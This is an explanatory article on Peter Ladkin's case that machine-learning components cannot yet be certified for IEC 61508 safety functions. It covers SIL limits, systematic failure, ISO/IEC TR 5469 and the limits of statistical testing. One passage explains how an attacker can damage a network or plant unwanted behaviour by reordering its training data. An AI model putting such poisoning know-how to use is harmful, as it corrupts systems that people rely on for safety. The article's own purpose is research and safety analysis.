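# Peter Ladkin's argument that machine-learning components cannot yet be certified for safety functions

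## What a safety function must be shown to do

Peter Bernard Ladkin, a computer scientist and system-safety engineer in Bielefeld, Germany, has argued since at least 2018 that engineers lack the means to show that a machine-learning component is safe enough to carry a safety function. A machine-learning component, usually a neural network, is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, as when a shutdown valve closes before a pressure vessel bursts. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it "an open question" how engineers may verify and validate such components in safety-critical applications, rather than saying that machine learning cannot be certified. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the need.

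Ladkin worked for many years at the University of Bielefeld, where his research group, RVS, describes his company, Causalis, as a tech-transfer company. Ladkin (2018), in *IEC Technical Specification on Formal Methods*, says his work in the German national standards committee began in 2010. Ladkin (2019), in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, says he was on both teams then revising IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety. Both are posts to the System Safety mailing list, which the university hosts and where safety engineers and committee members debate such matters. He also made some of his case on machine learning there.

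### How IEC 61508 works

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronic and software safety systems working correctly. It includes an automatic stop on a machine, for example, but not a thick wall around it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of the standard in the late 1990s, after a similar dispute over software. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course text *Functional Safety*, recounts that engineers once built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and many distrusted the programmable controllers that arrived in the 1980s. They found software harder to understand than wiring, and they worried that a fault in it could stay hidden for a long time until a rare condition triggered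 it. The industry responded with the standard, which sets conditions under which software may perform a safety function.

Suppose a robot arm moves parts in a factory cell that workers sometimes enter. A neural network trained on labelled pictures sorts each frame from a camera above the cell into "person" or "no person". When the network outputs "person", a controller stops the arm. This stop is the safety function, and it can work only if the network does. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, give protective stops and emergency stops as standard examples of safety functions.

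Under IEC 61508, engineers begin with the "equipment under control", here the arm and its ordinary controller, without any safety system. They list the hazards, such as a heavy arm moving fast, and the events that could expose someone to them. They estimate how often each event would happen and how bad the outcome could be, and compare that risk with what authorities, the company or society will accept. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it, and they assign some of the reduction to a safety function.

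The amount they assign determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from SIL 1 to SIL 4 that limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The level applies to the function ("stop the arm when a person enters"), not to the camera or the controller on its own. The next steps are to write a specification of the safety requirements, design the function, and produce evidence that the design meets its SIL. After start-up, the owner keeps recording failures and rechecks the reliability figures. An independent company, such as TÜV or exida, usually examines a manufacturer's evidence and issues the certificate.

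Lundteigen gives the limits for all four levels. The middle column applies to functions needed less than once a year on average, and the right-hand column to functions needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
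| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function that may fail once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. If the plant needs it once a year, it will fail to stop a hazardous event about once in 200 years.

People walk into a robot cell far more often than once a year, so the hourly column applies. If the risk analysis results in a SIL 2 requirement, the function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous operation. If people enter ten times an hour, the network must miss fewer than one entry in ten million, and that leaves no allowance for a broken camera or a stuck relay.

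### Random and systematic failure

Engineers can calculate such a figure for hardware from maintenance records, because relays weld shut and sensors drift at a fairly steady rate across a large stock of identical parts. These are called random failures. A second camera helps against them because two cameras will seldom break in the same hour.

Software fails because of a fixed cause in its specification or design, not because it wears out, and every copy fails whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Running a second copy of the program on another computer gives no protection against it. Ladkin (2011) explains in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that statistical methods could not assess software at anything like the level that safe operation needs, because the tests would take far too long. Partly for that reason, the standard's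 requirements on software mostly concern how people develop it.

In practice this means following tables in Part 3 of the standard, on software, which list development techniques and grade each one for each SIL, from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". Part 7 describes the techniques. Its first edition gives the aim of structured programming as a program that is "practical to analyse without it being executed" (IEC, 2000). Programmers pursue this aim by splitting the code into small modules, keeping the number of possible paths through each one low, and keeping the relation between inputs and outputs as simple as they can. Another technique excludes memory that the program allocates while running, because neither a compiler nor any other off-line tool can check it in advance. If a routine calls itself, there must be a clear criterion that makes the depth of the calls predictable.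 These techniques presuppose that someone has written down what the program should do, and that a person or a tool can follow how it does it.

In the same 2011 paper, Ladkin objected that nobody had reliably demonstrated a causal link between the process and the quality of the product, which also depends on how well people do the work. His example was "formal methods", the use of mathematics and logic to specify and check software. The 2010 edition highly recommends them at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but, as he complained again in 2018, does not define them. If a summer intern uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements, it is unclear whether the company has used formal methods. The intern may have written the requirements down wrongly, or the design in the product may differ from the one the intern checked.

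Ladkin wanted evidence about the software itself. An assessor should know what the software must and must not do, that the code on the processor meets those requirements, and that it is free of "dangerous quirks". He proposed a chain of demonstrations that the design fulfils the requirements, the source code fulfils the design, and the machine code fulfils the source code. His later work on machine learning starts from this position, which already asked more of ordinary software than the standard did. An engineer who is content with the standard's process rules need not share that starting point.

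### What the evidence would be for the robot cell

Ladkin tests a requirement by asking whether it stays clear when applied to real situations. His example is a rule about shutting the door after the horse has bolted. It is unclear whether the horse has bolted once it has the idea and starts to move, or only when it is disappearing over the horizon at full speed. A specification for the robot cell might begin with "stop the arm when a person enters", which is unclear in the same way. Someone must decide whether a hand across the boundary counts as a person entering, and whether a worker crouching behind a pallet with only a boot in view counts too.

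A conventional safeguard avoids most of this. A light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance, must stop the arm within a set number of milliseconds if anything breaks a beam, and this requirement can be written without referring to people. The network's requirement has to refer to people, but its input is a grid of pixel values, so a complete specification would have to state which of all possible grids show a person.

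An analysis would be an argument from the design, without running the system, that every picture of a person in the cell leads to a stop. An engineer can trace the few paths from "beam broken" to "motor off" in the light curtain's program. The network's program is also short, mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and an engineer can check that it never divides by zero or overruns its memory. But which people the network misses depends on the trained numbers that the loop multiplies by, and checking the loop does not check those numbers. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German body that deals with standards for safety at work, says that a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full, which makes a full evaluation hard.

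The failure rate would be the number of times per hour that someone enters and the arm keeps moving. The network seems less unusual here, because a tester can count misses without understanding the trained numbers, but the count holds only for conditions like those of the test. A new uniform or low winter sun through the window could change the rate even if the network stayed the same.

### What the standard has on artificial intelligence

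The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3, still in force in mid-November 2026, has an entry on artificial intelligence in its table of techniques for software architecture. The table grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, presents this as guidance on the use of AI in general. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and counts IEC 61508 among the conservative standards that "practically forbid AI in many critical infrastructures".

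The entry, whose full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers only the use of AI to forecast and correct faults in a running system. According to the matching clause in Part 7, as quoted by Analog Devices, AI-based systems may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". A network that detects people in a camera image does not correct faults, so the entry does not apply to it. A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to give reasons and agree them with the assessor.

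So the 2010 edition does not ban machine learning. But the builder of the robot cell must still show that the network meets the rest of Part 3, including the requirements for a specification and analysable code. The effect may therefore be close to a ban, even though the entry that people read as one does not impose it.

The table of techniques in the railway industry's software standard, *Railway Applications*, has a broader entry, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The working group in charge plans an amendment to clarify that the table is primarily about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to, for example, support tools.

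A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC's records for Part 1 (IEC, 2026) and Part 3 (IEC, 2026) show that voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new Part 1 will mention AI in its scope, under the name "software technology class". The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI that gives guidance but sets no requirements. Roughly, class I is AI software that engineers can develop under the existing safety standards, class II is software that needs further methods, and class III is software for which nobody yet has adequate methods. The 2025 draft, as reproduced in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies to class I as it stands, but to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification meant to contain the requirements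 that TR 5469 lacks. The draft does not list class III software as covered, although a note allows a SIL for the hardware that runs it. The robot cell's computer could therefore have a SIL even though the network running on it does not.

Part 3 is less clear. The scope line of its 2025 draft, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, applies the document to class I and then lists classes II and III without a verb, so it is unclear whether the document covers them. The final version's list of ten main changes includes clearer requirements on formal methods but does not mention AI. The equivalent list for Part 1 cites clauses on human factors and security but none on AI, and it mentions references to external guidance. If the final text keeps the draft's division, an assessor of the robot cell would first have to decide which class the network belongs to, and for anything beyond class I would have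 to look outside IEC 61508 for the rest of the requirements.

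## Ladkin's case on specification and analysis, 2018 to 2025

TR 5469 classifies AI software by whether engineers have adequate methods for developing it. Ladkin had classified neural networks more roughly in November 2018, using a scheme he took from aviation rather than from IEC 61508.

Ladkin (2018) wrote *AI and safety* after a discussion about a researcher in "AI safety". He quoted a research agenda from that field, which included data poisoning, models that nobody can interpret, and keeping future systems under human control. He saw no connection in it to harm or damage, and wondered whether the field actually meant reliability. Safety and reliability are different, since a robot arm that has permanently broken down is harmless but useless. His complaint was partly unfair, because a system outside human control could clearly hurt people. But the agenda didn't name the harm, which is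 where safety engineers begin.

Later that day, in reply to Olwen Morgan, who wanted engineers to build up experience of what goes wrong, Ladkin pointed to the risk assessment in IEC 61508, applied to one network in one particular place in one particular system. He then summarised a book on neural networks in aerospace, co-edited by Johann Schumann of NASA, in three verdicts:

- Statically trained networks, whose weights (the trained numbers) stay fixed in use: "maybe", if someone can work out the Lyapunov functions.
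- Dynamically trained networks, which keep changing their weights in use: "no".
- Dynamic networks that also learn unsupervised, from data without right answers attached: "forget it for the foreseeable future".

Engineers use a Lyapunov function, a stand-in for energy, to prove that a control system is stable. Let x be the gap between an aircraft's actual attitude and the one the pilot wants. The engineer looks for a function V(x) that is zero when x is zero, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the aircraft moves. If one exists, small disturbances die out. For a system that follows dx/dt = −x, V = x² works because dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x², which is negative unless x is zero. If the control loop includes a network with frozen weights, the network's output affects dx/dt, and the engineer must show that V still falls. If the network keeps learning, the proof must also cover every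 set of weights it might reach.

These verdicts do not transfer directly to the robot cell. Ladkin based them on the very low risk that airworthiness rules require, around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for critical control systems. The SIL 2 limit for the cell is a thousand times looser, so a "no" for aircraft does not settle the question for the cell. The "maybe" is also of little help, because the cell's network, though it has fixed weights, sorts pictures and does not steer anything towards a target. A proof of stability would not show whether it misses a crouching worker.

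### Whether a trained network fails systematically

In *Failure Modes in ML* (December 2019), Ladkin defended a taxonomy of machine-learning failures that he had posted to the list. Another member, Bruce Hunter, suggested that such failures resemble systematic ones because they follow "in a deterministic way" from the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin questioned this because training involves trillions of calculations on rounded numbers, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

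Rounding does make the order of a calculation matter. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, so training the same network twice can produce different weights. But an unpredictable effect may still be deterministic. Once the weights are fixed, the same picture gives the same output on the same computer with the same order of operations. Under those conditions, a network that misses a worker in a grey coat in one picture will miss the worker every time it processes that picture. Hunter's description therefore fits the finished network fairly well, and Ladkin's doubt applies more strongly to training.

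Ladkin did not oppose machine learning on the roads. In the same post he judged that California's oversight of automated vehicles was going reasonably well. He also wished that Waymo, the self-driving car company, would test in his village, because drivers there often took a blind curve at twice the 30 km/h limit and everyone behind a Waymo car would have to slow down.

### The dispute over TR 5469

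By early 2021, people working on TR 5469 were suggesting that it was nearly ready. Ladkin (2022), in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, recalls doubting that many of them understood machine learning, and he wrote a critical note in April 2021. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) summed up his argument by saying that the draft's authors "had got the wrong end of the stick". Banks (2022), in *Current Affairs in Standardisation*, reported that groups for road vehicles and health informatics were already using the draft as an input, and that the UK had unsuccessfully asked the road-vehicle group to wait a year.

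The 2024 paper on "oracular subsystems" presents the case in full. Ladkin first distinguishes older AI, which follows explicit rules, from trained networks. Engineers can mostly check rule-based AI by standard methods. They usually treat a trained network as a "black box", and the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, though he calls it controversial. He sees two tasks: enclosing the black box safely within a larger system, and getting better evidence from the network's structure and training history.

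Most of the paper, however, concerns the network's place in the system. According to the passage of TR 5469 that Ladkin quotes, AI often combines a "model" with an "algorithm". The model holds information, such as how to tell inputs apart, and the algorithm uses the model and the inputs to infer something, "e.g. to make a prediction". Like a software library, the algorithm is largely independent of the application's purpose, so engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508. Ladkin interprets the model as an oracle, a component that the rest of the system queries for information about some domain.

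The robot cell fits this description well, with the network as the oracle and the controller's ordinary code as the algorithm that queries it. Some theorem provers fit it too, because their general logic program passes arithmetic questions to a separate decision procedure.

His counterexample is an adaptive flight controller. Sensors measure the aircraft and its surroundings, and a component combines the measurements into a description of the current state. The controller, which contains a neural network, uses that description to issue commands to the actuators. The aircraft moves, and the sensors measure again. The learned part sends no queries, and it outputs a command rather than a prediction. It also embodies the system's whole purpose, so nobody could treat it like a software library. Wrong commands could cause harm directly, and any safety function would have to go between the controller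 and the actuators.

Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and a command "irreconcilable". But he concedes that prediction is only TR 5469's example of an output, and says he did not explore others. A command could be another output, so this difference does not prove that TR 5469's picture excludes flight controllers.

A further difficulty is that the June 2022 draft, part of which Ladkin reprints in an appendix, lists neural networks among its examples of algorithms and allows that models may be products of training. The algorithm could therefore be the network's arithmetic and the model its weights. An adaptive controller would fit that division, because the arithmetic is generic and the weights contain what the network has learned about flying. Ladkin instead matches "model" to the component that represents the aircraft's current state.

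The committee is partly to blame for the confusion because it defined neither word in TR 5469. Ladkin points out that the companion standard on AI terms defines only a "machine learning algorithm", which sets a model's parameters from data, while the general electrotechnical vocabulary defines an algorithm as instructions for calculating outputs from inputs. An assessor following the AI standard would examine the training code, while one following the general vocabulary would examine the code running on the robot's computer.

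Even on the more generous reading, the picture leaves out feedback. Each command to an aircraft changes what the sensors measure next, so a small error can grow over many steps, and checking outputs one at a time may not reveal it. If the model's weights also change in flight, the model in use is no longer the one engineers assessed on the ground. TR 5469 partly addresses such systems, since its scope, as given in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control.

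There was little disagreement about the black-box problem. According to the draft, models such as neural networks can be "too complex to be understood, analysed and verified", and assessing them another way can be a major challenge.

### What NASA flew

Ladkin's flight examples come from NASA, and one of them appears to be wrong. In 1989 a DC-10 lost the use of all its control surfaces, and the crew tried to land at Sioux City by varying engine thrust. NASA later built a system that flew an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, by engine thrust alone. Ladkin says that a deep neural network translated the pilots' usual inputs into thrust and kept learning during flight.

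*Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes a simpler system. The pilot set a direction with an autopilot knob and a climb or descent angle with a thumbwheel. The software compared these settings with the sensor readings, multiplied the errors by gains (fixed or scheduled numbers), limited the results and sent thrust commands to the engines. It also added up small persistent errors over time so that it could remove them. These are ordinary feedback laws and include no neural network. The system worked well and made three landings without the normal flight controls, but it is not evidence about machine learning. Ladkin cited this project in 2019 for his remark that the networks which "worked" best were dynamic ones, but it cannot support that remark.

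NASA flew neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report tests in which a conventional controller calculated commands from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three small networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. The networks had 7, 6 and 10 weights, and each essentially computed a weighted sum of its inputs. A learning rule ran 80 times a second and adjusted the weights if the aircraft's response was far enough from the intended one. The engineers limited the size of the weights, and a separate processor ran safety monitors.

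They tested it by freezing the left half of the tail surface that controls both pitch and roll and having two pilots fly in formation with the networks on and off. With the networks on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilots' corrections added to the motion.

The F-15 shows, as Ladkin argues, that a learned component's output can reach the actuators continuously without anyone querying it. But it is a poor example of a deep network acting as the whole controller. In his introduction, Ladkin describes adaptive control more accurately, as a conventional system whose commands a network modifies.

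It also separates two difficulties that the term "black box" covers. The F-15 networks had only 23 weights, few enough for an engineer to write down, but those weights changed in flight. The robot cell's weights stay fixed, but there may be millions of them, and nobody can explain what most of them do. A ban on learning in use would remove only the F-15's difficulty.

### Precise, accurate and traceable

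Ladkin also proposes concepts for assessing an oracle that apply directly to the cell. A "domain" is a collection of types of object with their properties, relations and operations. The cell's domain would include people, body parts, pallets and the floor boundary. A "model" is any computational means of answering questions about a domain and deciding whether assertions about it, such as "a person is inside the boundary", are true.

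A domain is "precise" to the extent that its questions have determinate answers in the real world, and "vague" to the extent that they do not. A model is as precise or vague as its domain. Arithmetic is precise, but the cell is vague because of cases like the hand across the line.

Ladkin says that people use deep networks to build vague models. By his definition, though, the vagueness comes from the domain, and a network that only compares two whole numbers would be precise. Engineers can also reduce vagueness without changing the network, for instance by deciding that any visible body part past the line counts as a person. That would leave far fewer doubtful cases.

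A model is "accurate" to the extent that its answers agree with the real ones, and a vague model can still be accurate. Ladkin's example is a network that sorts medical scans into normal and anomalous. It has to translate pixels into anatomy correctly and then pick out the right areas of concern. For the cell, the network has to recognise a body in the pixels and place it on the correct side of the line. If it failed, an engineer would want to know which of these two steps went wrong.

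A model is "traceable" if it can output, on request, a chain of reasoning that shows its answer to be correct or justified. The scan network might list the organs it identified, for a doctor to check. The cell's network could outline a worker and mark the foot that crossed the line, which would help engineers investigate an unnecessary stop. Traceability helps less with the dangerous error of missing a person, because to justify "no person" the network would have to account for everything in the picture, including the boot behind the pallet.

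Ladkin says that to assess safety, engineers need to know which queries the system makes and whether they can argue that the model is accurate on them. An adaptive controller must be accurate on every input within its operating limits. He leaves open how to turn this into a measure of risk, which he calls "the big question". This is a large omission in a paper on functional safety, since every SIL is a limit on dangerous failures.

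Suppose, as a made-up example, that the cell's network misses a person in 1% of frames, and the arm stops in time if any of the first four frames is right. If the misses are independent, all four frames fail in one in 100 million entries (0.01⁴), well within the limit of one in ten million from the SIL 2 example. If the worker's clothing causes the misses, all four frames probably fail together. The arm then keeps moving in one in 100 entries, which is 100,000 times the limit, even though the accuracy per frame is the same.

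The sequence of a system's classifications can also matter. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the system had sensed her but kept changing and resetting its classification of her in the five seconds before the collision.

### Same data, different networks

From 2022 Ladkin also relied on two findings about training. Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, found that an attacker could damage a network just by changing the order of its training data. Order matters because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. If a single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example, the examples 0 and then 1 bring it to 0.5, but 1 and then 0 bring it to 0.25. By choosing the order, the researchers could stop a network from learning or teach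 it behaviour that an attacker wanted. They chose these orders to cause harm, so the result does not show that an ordinary random shuffle is dangerous.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant to a factory with no attacker. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The networks scored almost equally on ordinary test pictures, but their scores differed much more on altered pictures, such as ones with blur or changed contrast. Two versions of the cell's network could therefore pass the same test even if only one of them would recognise workers in a new uniform.

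Later work has made the differences under ordinary conditions look less serious. Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, found that much of the variation in test scores between training runs comes from which pictures happen to be in the test set, and that the networks hardly differ in accuracy over the whole population those pictures are drawn from. This finding does not apply to pictures of a new uniform, which lie outside that population.

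In June 2022 Ladkin told the list that, partly because of these results, senior people in AI thought it quite possible that deep learning "does not work", and that someone had suggested reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as more promising. Deep learning does work. It produced the large language models that followed and most of the major advances in AI since, and reinforcement learning has become one of the main ways to train deep networks rather than a replacement for them. The 2024 paper makes only the narrower claim that some networks are underspecified and that this is relevant to their accuracy and traceability.

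The narrower claim matters for certification because the evidence for a trained network belongs to one particular set of weights. A developer can normally get the same program by compiling the same source code twice with the same tools, but training a network twice may produce two components that behave differently in rare conditions. If the factory adds pictures of the new uniform and trains again, the assessor can't assume that the old test results still hold.

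Ladkin's position on IEC 61508 had hardened by July 2025. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) told Les Chambers that nobody he knew working on the standard's third edition saw any way for a deep network to meet Part 3. He said many of them were nevertheless working on TS 22440 so that engineers could use such networks in enclosed form.

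## Whether a failure rate can be shown by testing

If nobody can follow how a network reaches its answers, engineers might still count how often the answers are wrong. In 2024, Ladkin called this possible in theory but controversial. He was much firmer about software in general in February 2025, when the mailing list was discussing Paul Sherwood's talk on measuring risk in critical software, given at the open-source conference FOSDEM (2025). In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Ladkin (2025) wrote that statistical evaluation cannot "establish positively" that a safety function meets SIL 2, SIL 3 or SIL 4. It can show in hindsight that a system was good enough, but usually only after years or decades of operation. He credited the result to a 1993 paper by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability. The thread was about complex software on multicore processors,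 not machine learning, but the same arithmetic applies to a network.

### How long the test must run

If the robot cell's safety function fails dangerously at a constant average rate of r per hour, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−rt). When t is 3/r, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who sees no failure in 3/r hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, because a system with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing by then. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs 4.6/r hours without a failure. If the plant needs the function only occasionally, 95% confidence requires about 3/p demands without a failure, where p is the permitted probability of failure per demand.

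*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for each SIL. The table below gives the paper's 95% figures and converts the hours into calendar time.

| Level | Failure-free demands (occasional use) | Failure-free hours (frequent or continuous use) | One cell | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
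| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

At ten entries an hour, the SIL 2 test of the cell requires 3 million hours, or 30 million entries, without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

A manufacturer with 1,000 cells running day and night could collect the hours needed for SIL 2 in four months. It could do this before giving the network any safety role, with light curtains stopping the arms while the computers only logged what the network would have done. The same cells would need 34 years to collect the hours for SIL 4, and the factories would probably have replaced the robots by then.

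Functions in the column for occasional use need far less testing. A test rig could produce 300 demands in a day if each took a few minutes. Ladkin's "SIL 2 to SIL 4" therefore includes requirements that could be tested in a day and others that would take 34,000 years.

### What the count takes for granted

Part 7 of IEC 61508 has an annex on this kind of evaluation. Assessors had told Ladkin about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a SIL, and he and Littlewood wrote their paper partly to explain why that usually fails. The evaluation requires that the software stay the same and that its output depend only on the current input. The probability of failure must be constant, and one demand must not affect the next. Future inputs must arrive with the same frequencies as the recorded ones, and someone must have noticed every failure.

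A frozen network meets the condition about inputs better than much ordinary software does. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, gives the example of a program that never resets a one-byte counter. The counter overflows on the next increment after 255, so whether the program works depends on how often it has run before. A network that classifies one frame at a time has no such counter, although the controller around it may.

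The condition on future inputs is harder to meet, though Ladkin sometimes overstates it. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Ladkin (2016) calls it a strict requirement that every future input have a value already seen in the record. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed when one input took values outside previous experience. By that rule nobody could test a camera system, because no two frames match pixel for pixel. The mathematics doesn't require inputs to repeat. Ladkin and Littlewood define the failure probability as the chance of failing on an input drawn at random from those the software will meet. A random sample is evidence about inputs outside the sample, just as an opinion poll is evidence about people who weren't polled. The mix of situations in front of the camera does have to stay the same.

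In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy will be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, it is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers list the conditions a system will meet, with a probability for each and rules for how they depend on one another, and then draw test cases in those proportions. For the robot cell, someone would have to estimate how often workers crouch, carry boxes or wear grey, and errors in those estimates would lead to errors in the failure rate.

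A large number of entries can also provide less evidence than it appears to. Suppose the same 3,000 workers make all 30 million entries, and the network's misses depend mostly on build and clothing. The test then provides strong evidence about those workers in those clothes, but for newly hired workers it supports only the claim that the network overlooks fewer than one person in a thousand, because it has sampled only 3,000 people.

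Retraining breaks the assumption that the software stays the same. If the manufacturer updates the weights every month, the 1,000 cells collect only about 730,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, that supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 4 per million hours, which is SIL 1. The manufacturer could argue that the new version is probably at least as good as the old one, but would need evidence for that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the same problem for ordinary bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

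Some misses also go unnoticed. If a worker walks in and out unharmed while the arm keeps moving, the log may show nothing unusual. The light curtain would register most of these cases, but pallets also break its beams, so a person has to sort the records. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment classifies each result correctly. With 30 million entries to check, the people labelling the pictures may also overlook a worker's boot behind a pallet.

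### The dispute over the 1993 paper

Derek Jones (2025), who writes about evidence-based software engineering, objected in the February thread that Littlewood and Strigini had shown only that such evidence takes a lot of work and may cost too much. Ladkin answered that what people choose to write in a paper often differs from its important result. He had worked on the issue with Littlewood and others for more than 16 years and asked readers to take his word for it. Jones then described the 1993 work as a position paper with "back of the envelope calculations" and recommended a 2002 paper by Bishop and Bloomfield for the full mathematics. He thought meeting SIL 2 to SIL 4 was "not impossible" but would probably cost more than most people would accept. Ladkin replied that the calculations were precise and that Jones had probably not understood them.

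Ladkin is right about the calculations. Littlewood and Strigini prove, for instance, that if a program has run for t hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours in the robot cell, the odds are even for the next 1,000, but SIL 2 requires an average of more than a million hours between failures. Earlier evidence about the program can help, but not by much. Engineers who test for only a thousand hours and want even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially have to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

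They also explain that debugging doesn't close the gap, because common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

However, the paper does not contain the result that Ladkin attributes to it. It is about "ultra-high" dependability, and Littlewood and Strigini's example is the requirement that airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They do not mention SILs, since the first edition of IEC 61508 was still years away. A billion failure-free hours would take 1,000 aircraft 114 years of non-stop flying, and they did not expect better statistics to help. "Expensive" understates that difficulty, so Ladkin's argument is the stronger one at the strict end of SIL 4, but this does not settle the question for the much looser SIL 2 limit.

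Littlewood and Strigini's later writing is closer to Jones. In their 2011 review, they complain that readers thought they had set fixed numerical limits. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation each claim needs, so that readers could judge whether they had "sufficient funds" for it. Their 2022 paper, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, adds a case in which testing worked. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which is the strict end of SIL 2 for systems used occasionally. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

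Ladkin knew of such cases, since his 2016 slides list a reactor shutdown that must work 999 times out of 1,000 under "What Works" and aircraft flight control under what does not. In 2015 he and Littlewood had written only of "significant obstacles" to relying on testing alone at SIL 2 to SIL 4. His 2025 statement is stronger than both. It is about right for functions in constant use at SIL 4 but wrong for functions used occasionally at SIL 2. For the robot cell at SIL 2, whether testing can show the failure rate depends on whether the manufacturer has a fleet and can keep both the network and the workplace the same for four months.

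### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers can avoid some of the testing by combining components that are unlikely to fail together. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, use this approach to argue for SIL 3. Their system is for driverless freight trains on open track at up to 120 km/h. It fails dangerously when it reports "no obstacle" and there is one, and the limit for such failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

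They accept that a single network cannot achieve this. Each of their detection modules has two channels, one with a network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train uses three such modules and falls back to a safe state unless all three agree. If the voting hardware works, the train misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

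The assessment has five steps. The engineers first list the ways one module could overlook an obstacle. They then test each channel to estimate its error rate, and test separately whether the two channels fail independently. They convert these results into failures per hour using a Markov model, which lists the module's possible states and the rate at which it moves between them. Finally, they combine the results for the three modules.

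Testing the network by simply counting its misses would take too many pictures, so Gleirscher and colleagues first divide the pictures it labels as obstacles into classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's classification changing. The testers then draw random obstacle pictures from a large database until they have drawn at least one from every class. If many pictures fit no class, the network is missing real obstacles, and the engineers retrain it and start again.

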